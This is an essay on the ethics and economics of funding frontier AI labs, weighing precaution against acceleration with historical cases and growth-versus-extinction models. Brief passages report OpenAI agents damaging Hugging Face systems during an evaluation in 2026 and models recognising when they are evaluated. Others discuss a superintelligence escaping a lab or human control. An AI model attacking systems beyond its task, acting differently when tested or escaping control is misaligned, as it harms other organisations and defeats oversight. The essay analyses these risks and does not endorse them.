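Many useful inventions have done serious harm. Thomas Midgley invented a lead additive for petrol, which made car engines more reliable, and Freon, a chemical used in refrigerators. The additive caused lead poisoning, Freon helped deplete the ozone layer, and governments eventually banned both, according to Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*.

Going without a technology does harm too, although the victims are harder to identify. Econlib (2007) argues that when somebody prevents progress, the benefits people never see are as much a loss as the losses they do see. Patenting of medical implants fell by 35% when product liability law looked likely to become stricter for them, according to research by Galasso and Luo that Gans (2024) cites, so some patients may have waited longer for a better device. Gans also notes that hardly any technology is harmless,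 so a ban on funding harmful ones would cover nearly everything.

The philosopher Max More turned this reasoning into a rule in *The Proactionary Principle*. The strict precautionary principle requires developers to show that a new technology is safe, while More puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict it. They must count the benefits that a restriction would prevent, and they should deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. He argues that if earlier generations had applied strict precaution, the world would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

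The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a more basic objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Strict precaution forbids any step that might cause serious harm, but doing nothing can also cause serious harm. If a regulator delays a drug to check its safety, patients may die waiting for it. Strict precaution therefore forbids both approving the drug and delaying it, so it gives no guidance.

Marc Andreessen applied the argument to AI in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that people will die if AI is slowed down, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Andreessen co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest in the conclusion, though that doesn't determine whether he is right about the deaths.

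These writers mostly argue against government restrictions on what people may do. An investor who declines to buy a lab's shares restricts nobody, so More's burden of proof doesn't apply to that decision. In a later article, More listed pressure from "socially responsible investing" funds among the alternatives to restricting a technology.

More and Sunstein also allow for extreme cases. In the revised *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), More gives priority to irreversible harms over temporary ones, dangers to human life over other dangers, certain threats over uncertain ones, and immediate threats over distant ones. Superintelligence could therefore rank high for the severity of its possible harms but low because they are uncertain and distant. Sunstein goes further and supports special precautions against possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided people also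 weigh the downsides of those precautions. So even critics of precaution can treat AI differently from a new drug if AI could cause such a catastrophe.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that AI is a special case. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed the economy over several decades. Developers can improve a model quickly, but businesses then have to build products around it, reorganise their work and, in safety-critical fields, show that it is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor think that both the benefits and the dangers come mostly from using AI, so they expect slow adoption to give people time to correct mistakes.

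Narayanan and Kapoor also think that competition to cut safety is an old problem that regulation has solved before. Steamboat companies, mines and meatpackers once neglected safety because other people bore the harm from accidents. Regulation made the companies pay for that harm, and they stopped competing to cut safety. The self-driving car industry did better from the start. Waymo, which had a cautious reputation, became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks. They concede that social media turned out worse, partly because it is hard to prove which harms the platforms caused.

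They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues the wrong goal with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

An important difference from the asteroid is that astronomers could study YR4 without bringing it closer, while researchers learn how advanced AI behaves largely by building it. Some of the spending that would resolve the uncertainty therefore also hastens the possible danger. That is a reason to fund research on the risk itself, which Narayanan and Kapoor support.

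The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence against another part of their argument. They expected a system to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, so that bad behaviour would lead to a quick redesign. OpenAI did respond to the attack, as they would predict. But its agents did the damage during an evaluation, before any business had adopted them, and slow adoption does not prevent harm at that stage.

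Narayanan's position has become more conditional. O'Reilly quoted him as saying that even recursive self-improvement would not be an exception to the usual slow pattern. But in July 2026 he told an AI conference that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, which he said recursive self-improvement could cause (Narayanan, 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. He also said in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that existential threats are a valid concern and that he is glad people study them.

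Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that by "normal" they don't mean mundane or predictable. *AI is not normal technology* accepts the slow start but rejects the rest of their view, arguing that gradual early effects don't show that AI resembles past technologies. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes that AI will spread slowly, and objects to giving a risk low priority because it is speculative. This last objection seems right for an investor, because when a risk might be zero or might be large, the uncertainty is a reason to find out more before adding to the risk.

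### Four ways to compare the risks

The comparison with other technologies is easier to judge as four questions: how large the loss can get, whether anyone can undo it, whether small failures give warning of large ones, and who suffers.

| Failure | Limit on the loss | Can people undo it? | Do small failures come first? | Who suffers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner crash | Usually a few hundred deaths | Airlines can ground the type | Yes | Mostly people on board |
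| Escaped engineered microbe, as scientists feared in 1974 | Unknown, since it could spread | Perhaps not | Perhaps | Laboratory staff, then the public |
| Damage to the ozone layer | Worldwide but gradual | Over decades | Yes, scientists measured it early | Everyone |
| AI break-ins of 2026 | The affected systems | Mostly | Yes | Other organisations |
| Loss of control over superintelligence | Possibly none | Possibly not | Only if they resemble the large one | Everyone |

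Today's AI incidents look much like failures of other technologies, but the danger that the labs themselves have described to investors does not. Someone can reasonably group AI with aircraft and refrigerators only if they think that danger is impossible, because even a small chance of it makes the largest possible loss different in kind.

The atomic bomb, like AI, raised the fear of an unlimited loss. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might set off a reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that such a reaction could not sustain itself, and the first test went ahead in 1945. They could do the calculation because they largely understood the physics involved, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligent system would behave.

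Who suffers also affects how people judge the other questions. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, point out that how much evidence people demand before acting probably depends on whether they stand to gain or to be harmed. They give the example of fossil fuel companies, which benefit from quick action and don't bear the full cost of pollution. An investor in a frontier AI lab is in a similar position.

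### How aviation learned from crashes

Commercial flying became safe mainly because engineers investigated accidents. In January 1954, a Comet, the first type of jet airliner in service, broke up over the Mediterranean and killed 35 people. The airline grounded its Comets, made some changes and resumed flights in March without knowing the cause. Two weeks later another broke up, killing 21.

British investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered its internal pressure thousands of times to simulate repeated flights. This weakened the metal until it cracked, and stress was greatest near openings such as windows. The Comet's manufacturer and its competitors used the finding in later aircraft.

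Air travel kept getting safer for decades. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague calculated in 2024 that about one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977. By 2018 to 2022, it was one for every 13.7 million, a 39-fold improvement. Regulators also acted before accidents happened. According to Lawfare, the US Federal Aviation Administration has to approve a new aircraft before it flies, and other rules cover pilots, maintenance and passengers.

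Failures in advanced AI may be harder to detect, investigate and contain than failures in aviation. No single plane crash could kill so many people that nobody could investigate it, and the wreckage usually held clues. Airlines could then ground every aircraft of the same type. A company may run a very large number of copies of one AI model, all with the same flaws, so many could fail at once. An aircraft also doesn't behave differently during an inspection, but an AI model might. Anthropic has told investors that a model may recognise an evaluation.

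The Comet also shows the danger of returning an aircraft to service too early. The airline had a commercial reason to resume flights before anyone understood the first crash.

### How biologists paused in 1974

Recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms, is a closer comparison. In 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments. The group worried that bacteria carrying new genes might escape and spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. They had no evidence that this would happen, so the risk was speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

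Scientists largely respected the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for experiments they judged more dangerous. Researchers would do riskier experiments in sealed laboratories and use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside. They put off the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not occur.

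The pause doesn't seem to have slowed the field much. The biotechnology company Genentech began in 1976, and US regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria in 1982. The fears were exaggerated, as opponents of precaution can point out, but scientists learned this while working under the safeguards, and they still got the insulin. This history is therefore evidence against the claim that precaution ends progress, at least when the pause is short and comes with a plan for resuming work.

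It also shows how funders can enforce rules. The NIH could withdraw grants from institutions that broke its guidelines, and most of the research depended on public money. Private companies didn't have to follow the guidelines, though many did so voluntarily. Large investors in AI could likewise demand safety conditions in return for their money.

A comparable pause would be harder for AI. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and none of them had products to sell, whereas frontier labs have customers, shareholders and hundreds of billions of dollars in compute contracts. The biologists could also make escape less likely by choosing weak bacteria, but AI developers are trying to make their systems more capable. OpenAI's offline training environment is a form of containment, but nobody knows whether it would contain a much more capable model.

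### How liability makes firms pay

In most industries, investors don't need to weigh every danger to bystanders, because the law makes firms pay for the harm they cause. If a chemical plant has a 1% annual chance of an accident that would cost its neighbours $100 million, the owner can expect to pay an average of $1 million a year in damages. A precaution that removes the danger for less than that saves the owner money.

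Liability doesn't give a firm enough reason to take precautions when the damages exceed what the firm is worth. Suppose a precaution would cost a lab $3 billion and reduce the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $10 billion of damage on average, so it is worth taking. But if the lab is worth $1.8 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, its owners can't lose more than that. The precaution saves them $1.8 billion on average, less than it costs. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Kolt (2024) argues that AI developers spend too little on safety because they are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms they cause and are under pressure to outpace competitors.

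Liability fails completely if nobody survives to sue. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts charge for such dangers in advance, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a large one was possible. If a lab could expect 100 such accidents for every $10 trillion catastrophe, it would owe $100 billion for each accident, which a large lab might be able to pay. But a court would have to estimate that ratio, which nobody knows. The proposal also works only if a smaller accident happens first.

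### What insurers can add

An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has reason to check how a customer behaves. It can charge careful customers less, insist on precautions or refuse to cover the worst risks. If a lab has a 0.1% annual chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the insurer must charge at least $100 million a year to cover the expected loss. A precaution that halves the risk is then worth $50 million a year to the lab.

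Insurance can also make firms less careful because somebody else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers' checks on firms outweigh this effect. He thinks these checks could do the most good for catastrophes that hurt people other than the firm's customers, because market pressure discourages firms from selling dangerous products but gives them little reason to prevent such accidents.

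Trout doubts that this will happen without government action. He proposes requiring a few major AI developers to buy cover for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer would provide the cover, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. If one developer caused an accident, the others would share the cost, so each would have a reason to watch its rivals' safety. Trout works for an AI insurer, but the company did not fund the research.

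This approach works for nuclear power, but only up to a limit. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, reactor operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a major accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and operators aren't liable for damage beyond that. If an accident did more damage, Congress would have to decide who paid the rest.

Insurers couldn't pay in full either if the damage exceeded the whole industry's capacity, as Anthropic concedes it might, and insurance against extinction would be worthless because nobody would survive to be paid. Insurers could still make smaller disasters less likely by encouraging precautions, some of which might also prevent a larger one.

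### Whether market prices can reflect extinction

Mint reports that investors have begun to worry that AI could be both extremely capable and very dangerous. Market prices may not reflect that danger, because a trader who bets on extinction can't collect the winnings. Ordinary bets therefore give people little reason to reveal what they believe about it.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish found a way around this problem in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, because they may not live to spend the money. People who expect AI to make them much richer also have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. Both groups would rather borrow and spend now, which pushes up interest rates. Economists express this with a standard formula:

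*real interest rate = impatience + extinction hazard + γ × growth of consumption*

The real rate is the interest rate after inflation, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the real rate is 3%. An extinction hazard of 1.05% a year, or 10% over ten years, would raise it to about 4%. If people instead expected safe AI to raise consumption growth to 10% a year, the real rate would be 11%.

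When the researchers first presented the argument in January 2023, long-term real interest rates were low, so they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within the next 30 years. Either such AI was further away than many people in the industry believed, or investors were wrong.

Higher rates would be harder to interpret. A one-point increase could come from fear of extinction, hope of slightly faster growth, or technology companies borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres. Someone who expects extinction in 20 years also profits from a bet on interest rates only if other investors come to agree in time.

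Even if share prices correctly reflected the risk of extinction, they would not make a lab pay for the risk it adds, because that risk acts like a higher discount rate for every company, not only the labs. Suppose that shares are worth 25 times annual profit, which is one divided by a 4% gap between the discount rate and profit growth. If a lab adopts a faster plan that raises the annual risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the gap widens to 4.1% and all shares fall to 24.4 times profit, a loss of 2.4%. The lab's owners still gain financially if the plan raises its profits by more than 2.5%. The owners of every other company lose 2.4% and get nothing in return. People who own no shares could also die, but share prices don't reflect that possible loss.

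### When slower adoption is better

Firms will use a new technology too early and too widely if courts, insurers and markets don't charge them for the full danger it poses. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) calculate how fast society should adopt a new technology that may turn out to be harmful. In their model, each of many sectors, such as health care and banking, can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If the new technology is harmful, a disaster will eventually reveal the harm, and some of the sectors that adopted it won't be able to switch back.

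In a simplified version of the decision, one sector produces 1 unit a year with the new technology and *k* units with the old one.

1. Adopting the new technology gains the sector 1 − *k* this year.
2. With annual probability *p*, a disaster traps the sector in the new technology. This probability combines the chance that the technology is harmful, the rate of disasters if it is, and the chance that the sector can't switch back.
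3. A trapped sector suffers damage *d* each year, which grows with the technology. With a discount rate *r* and growth rates *g*ₙ for the new technology and *g*ₒ for the old, its future is worth (1 − *d*)/(*r* − *g*ₙ) instead of *k*/(*r* − *g*ₒ).
4. Adoption is worthwhile if this year's gain is at least as large as the expected loss. Solving for *d* gives the largest damage at which the sector should adopt:

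*d = 1 + (r − gₙ) × [(1 − k)/p − k/(r − gₒ)]*

This is the damage threshold that Acemoglu and Lensman derive in their online appendix, with output from the new technology set to 1.

Suppose the new technology is twice as productive as the old one, so *k* is 0.5, and the discount rate is 6%. The new technology improves by 3% a year and the old one by 1%. The new one has a 20% chance of being harmful, in which case a disaster arrives at a rate of 10% a year and half the sectors that use it are trapped. Then *p* is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1% a year.

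| Case | Largest annual damage at which the sector should adopt |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 2.2 times its output |
| New technology improves by 5% a year | 1.4 times |
| Eight years pass without a disaster | 3.7 times |
| Only a tenth of sectors are trapped | 8.2 times |

The model's most surprising result is in the second row, where faster improvement makes it better to wait because damage in a trapped sector grows as fast as the technology does. In the third row, after eight years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is harmful has fallen from 20% to about 10%, so more sectors can safely adopt it. The last row shows that if people could always undo a mistake, every sector should adopt the better technology at once.

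Firms adopt a new technology too early when they ignore part of the damage it could do. A tax on the technology would help, but a single tax rate can't fit sectors with very different risks. The best policy may combine a tax with limits on use in the most dangerous sectors, as Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explains.

The basic model assumes that people learn about a technology's harms as time passes, whether or not they use it. The conclusion changes if they learn mainly through use. Gans shows that faster adoption of AI can then be better, especially when people can reverse the decision. People learned about the risks of aviation this way. The argument supports trying AI in customer service, but it is a poor reason to test whether a superintelligence will stay under control.

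Acemoglu and Lensman study the use of a technology, whereas money for a frontier lab speeds up its development. In their model, a sector that waits to adopt the technology avoids the damage. But a superintelligent system that escaped from a lab could harm sectors that had never used it, so slowing adoption would not be enough and research itself would have to be limited. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, find that a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experiments gives a regulator the best worst-case guarantee. Because the tax is fixed, a developer still has reason to stop when the results look bad.

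### Funding protective technologies first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, an approach he called differential technological development. Society would slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones.

Suppose that AI able to help design a biological weapon will arrive in ten years, and a reliable defence in twelve, leaving the world exposed for two years. If investors speed up all technology equally, so that both arrive three years earlier, the gap is still two years. If they speed up only the defence by two years, the gap disappears. An investor who puts defence first can therefore still fund a great deal of new technology, so the objection that precaution ends progress is much weaker against this approach.

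Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in a 2022 paper and distinguished several kinds of protective technology. Some make a dangerous technology safer, as alignment research is meant to do for AI. Others defend against it, as vaccines do against engineered viruses. A third kind replaces it with something less dangerous. For example, a specialised program that predicts protein shapes might provide some of the medical benefits people expect from a general AI agent.

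Narayanan and Kapoor reach some of the same recommendations without sharing the fear of superintelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue for resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They propose screening orders for synthetic DNA, paying people to find software flaws, and helping hospitals, schools and power grids defend themselves against cyberattacks. These measures are useful whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology, although they wouldn't stop a system that could defeat every defence.

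They prefer building resilience to limiting who can obtain powerful AI, since they expect rivals to match the best models within months. The disagreement over limits matters less to an investor than to a government, because an investor can pay for defences without restricting anyone.

The main practical problem is that many of these defences earn little money. A hospital that strengthens its computers protects patients but may not be able to pay much for the work. Investors looking for high returns will usually prefer a frontier lab, so protective technology depends more on governments and donors. Defence is also hard to separate from attack when one general model can do both. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Lawfare suggests using such systems to repair flaws before hackers get access. Having the same technology first can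 give defenders an advantage, provided the developer is willing to delay its wider release.

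## Whether the benefits can justify the risk

The fourth premise of the acceleration argument is that the benefits of AI do not outweigh the added danger. Many supporters of rapid development reject this premise. They accept that superintelligence could kill everyone, but argue that it could also cure diseases, slow ageing and make people much richer, so waiting would also do harm.

### Trading growth against extinction

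Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, built two models to answer this. In the first, from Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a probability δ that everyone dies. A planner who gives everyone's welfare equal weight decides how many years to use it. The best time to stop is when

*v(c) = g/δ*

Here *g* is the growth rate, *c* is consumption per person (set to 1 today), and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by *g* but has probability δ of losing something worth *v*, so it is worth having as long as δ × *v* is less than *g*.

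US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption (*v* is about 6). AI must therefore bring at least six percentage points of growth to justify each percentage point of annual extinction risk. By this measure, 10% growth would justify a risk of 1% a year but not 2%.

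As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people care more about safety as they get richer, so *v* rises. The speed of the rise depends on γ from the interest-rate formula, also called the curvature of utility:

- if γ is 1, *v(c) = ū + ln c*
- if γ is above 1, *v(c) = ūc^(γ−1) − 1/(γ − 1)*

The constant *ū* is set so that *v* equals 6 today. Suppose that γ is 2 and the risk is 1% a year.

1. Today *c* is 1, so *ū* − 1 = 6 and *ū* is 7.
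2. The planner stops when *v* reaches 10%/1%, or 10. Solving 7*c* − 1 = 10 gives *c* = 1.57.
3. At 10% growth, consumption takes ln(1.57)/0.10 = 4.5 years to get there.
4. The chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 4.5), or about 4%.

| Curvature γ | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
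| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year, the best choice in every row is not to use the AI. Jones says he made up both risk figures to show how much the result depends on them.

The first row differs so much because utility has no upper limit when γ is 1, so enough wealth can make up for almost any risk. A planner with that utility function would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and many economists use values of γ above 1. Utility then has an upper limit, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it.

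### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model adds medical progress. Society either adopts AI and faces a single, immediate risk of extinction, or does without AI forever. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. If γ is 2 and people discount the future by an effective 1% a year before allowing for deaths, total welfare, measured in years of today's consumption, is

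*W = 7/(1% + m) − 1/(1% + m + g)*

where *m* is the death rate. Without AI, this is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. With 10% growth it rises to 342, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%.

| What AI brings | Total welfare | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 342 | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| Half the death rate, 2% growth | 438 | 26% |
| Half the death rate, 10% growth | 458 | 29% |

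The third row follows from Jones's formula, but he does not report that case. It shows that longer lives account for nearly all of the increase in acceptable risk. Extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does, so they can offset a much higher risk of death.

But this holds only if people can't get the longer lives in a safer way. If ordinary medicine or specialised AI programs would halve the death rate anyway, welfare without superintelligence would be 438 instead of 325, and the acceptable risk would fall from 29% to about 4%. An investor who justifies funding a frontier lab by its medical benefits therefore has to ask how many of those benefits depend on superintelligence.

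The second model also includes only two options, AI now or no AI ever, whereas an investor's money mostly affects how soon AI arrives. Jones points out that it may be best to wait while safety work can still lower the risk. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding growth without AI and the option to pause. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden found cases in which some pause was better than none.

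### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Even someone who accepts the risk has reason to spend money on reducing it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the same value of $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over 20 years, spending about 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

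Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

The estimates can go much higher. According to the investment newsletter *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, Jones's model supports spending 5.9% of GDP a year if the measures reduce the risk by 20% instead of half, and 29.5% if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren.

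With US GDP at around $30 trillion, even 1% would be about $300 billion a year. If its sample week was typical, Anthropic spent roughly 4% of its compute spending on safety research, or about $360 million in the first half of 2026. Jones's figure covers the whole country and every kind of protection, so no one should expect a single lab to match it. Still, the gap is so large that it is hard to accept his valuation of the benefits and also approve of how the labs now divide their money. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, says that planning for these dangers requires diverting money from the AI race to safety research.

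### What delay costs people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the strongest case that waiting is dangerous too. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will die without it. About 170,000 people already die every day. He counts only the interests of people alive now, an approach philosophers call person-affecting.

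In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A safe superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* can be as high as 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

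The 97% limit depends on giving a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. With a 3% annual discount rate, Bostrom's formula gives a limit of about 44%, or 72% if life after the launch is also twice as good. These limits also assume that the alternative to launching now is never launching. If safety research can reduce the danger, the better comparison is between launching now and launching later.

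The table gives his best waiting times without discounting. Safety progress is the percentage by which the remaining risk falls each year.

| Risk if launched now | Safety progress of 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

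As in Gan's model, delay is most useful when safety research is neither very slow nor very fast. A long wait is worthwhile only if the initial risk is also high.

These waits are probably too short. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people alive today will die decades from now. At 0.8%, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about 11 years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

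### How much risk a month may add

Bostrom's model also gives a test for the acceleration argument. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

*yearly fall in risk > m × (1 − risk) − 1/1,400*

where *m* is the death rate before the launch. The right side is the cost of a year's delay. Some people die who would otherwise have had a good chance of a very long life, and the small last term allows for deaths after the launch. Dividing by 12 gives the most that one month of acceleration may add to the risk before it does more harm than good. The figures below assume that the chance of catastrophe is 20%.

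| What counts | Annual danger of waiting | Most risk a month gained may add |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 0.16 percentage points |
| People alive now, at today's death rate | 0.8% | 0.05 points |
| Humanity's long-run survival | 0.1% | 0.007 points |

The last row uses a similar rule from *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021). For humanity as a whole, the danger of waiting is that something other than AI causes extinction first. The 0.1% is the yearly hazard from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration.

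In Gan's scenario, each month of acceleration adds 1.3 or 2.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, depending on the chance of catastrophe at full speed. Both figures are higher than the benefits can justify in any row of the table. If a month adds only 0.01 points, acceleration is better for people alive today but still slightly worse for humanity's long-run survival. At 0.1 points, the figure used in the worked example for a single investor, whether the benefits justify the risk depends on which death rate is right.

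In that example, $10,000 of new shares brought AI forward by a fortieth of a second and added 0.08 expected deaths. Nearly two people die every second, so if a safe superintelligence ended all deaths the moment it arrived, the same investment would prevent about 0.05 deaths. A 20% chance of catastrophe lowers this to 0.04, about half of the 0.08 deaths added. This estimate of the benefit is generous, since new treatments take time to test and reach everyone.

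### Speed first, then a pause

Bostrom favours moving quickly until developers have a system capable of AGI, then pausing before they deploy it widely, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Like Altman, he thinks safety research achieves more with advanced models to study. In one scenario, the remaining risk falls at a rate of 5% a year before AGI, 70% a year for the first 3.6 months afterwards and 25% a year for the following year. If the initial risk is 20% and AGI is five years away, the best pause is about nine months. If people could also skip the five years, the best course would be to do so and pause for 1.3 years.

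This version of the argument most favours investors, because their money shortens the first stage. But much depends on whether the pause then happens. The table shows the average number of years that people alive today could expect to live in that scenario, according to Bostrom's basic model without discounting.

| Path | At Bostrom's death rate | At today's death rate |
|---|---|---|
| AGI now, no pause | 1,120 | 1,120 |
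| AGI now, 1.3-year pause | 1,215 | 1,242 |
| AGI in five years, no pause | 1,049 | 1,143 |
| AGI in five years, 1.3-year pause | 1,105 | 1,232 |

At today's death rate, the best path is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause, but developing it quickly without a pause is the worst. The pause adds about 90 to 120 years of life expectancy, whereas developing superintelligence five years earlier adds only 10 years if the pause happens and reduces life expectancy by 23 if it doesn't. Someone who funds a lab on Bostrom's reasoning is therefore relying mainly on the lab to pause, which it has not yet decided to do.

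Investors have little assurance about whether a lab would pause, or for how long. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. He acknowledges that current leads are a few months. A lab that wanted to stop for 1.3 years would have to persuade its rivals to stop too, or let them overtake it.

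He also warns that badly designed pauses could backfire. Governments might drive research underground or into the military, build an oppressive system to enforce a ban, or turn a temporary halt into a permanent one. Most of these dangers come from state action, so they are a much weaker objection to an investor refusing to fund a lab.

Progress in medicine would weaken the case for hurrying. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is already available, the initial risk is 50% and the best pause is 1.3 years. If other medical advances had cut the death rate to the level it would reach after a safe launch, the best pause would be 6.3 years. Funding research on ageing is therefore another way to seek the same benefit as funding superintelligence, and success would reduce the harm of waiting.

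### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he also counted everyone who might live in the future. He later summarised the paper as showing that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. Suppose that civilisation could last a billion years and that each year is equally valuable. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth 10 million years of civilisation, while a one-year delay would lose only one.

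The two papers answer the question for different groups of people, so they do not contradict each other. Bostrom told readers of a forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth examining separately. A commenter objected that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have gone extinct long ago.

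People can give the future some weight without ignoring their own interests. Another commenter reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20% initial risk and safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay before launch rose from eight months to 11 years. Those people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to 6.3%.

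Jones gets a more surprising result when he lowers the discount rate. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because many future people would live longer too. This result assumes that AI is adopted now or never. If later generations could get the same longer lives from a safer AI, they would lose little from a delay of a few decades, so the 91% figure doesn't justify hurrying.

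Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, doubt that democratic governments can base policy on the distant future, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. Jones's figure of 1% of GDP comes from this kind of analysis, so the case for more safety work does not depend on resolving the disagreement about future generations.

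### Who gains and who agreed

Jones and Bostrom both add up gains and losses across everyone, but the gains from AI may not reach everyone. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have the most reason to want AI soon, because they have less to lose and some of them won't live long enough to benefit if it comes late. If society gives priority to the worst off, it should develop AI faster.

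In Jones's first model, with γ at 2 and a risk of 1% a year, a person who consumes half the US average would accept about an 11% chance of extinction. A person who consumes twice the average would accept none, because their *v* is already 13 and AI adds only ten percentage points of growth for each point of risk. These results assume that AI raises everyone's consumption at the same rate. If the poorer person's consumption grew by only 2% a year, the risk would not be worth it for them either. The risk could be worth it for the richer person if they owned shares that grew fast enough. So the same risk can be worth taking for an investor but not for a neighbour with the same income who doesn't own such shares.

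A commenter on Bostrom's paper fears that if a few powerful people control a superintelligence that does what they want, everyone else could end up in permanent servitude. Bostrom's models leave this possibility out because the only outcomes they include are death and a much better life. Another reader replied that the economic reason for servitude disappears once machines do every job better than people, though this would not stop rulers who enjoyed domination.

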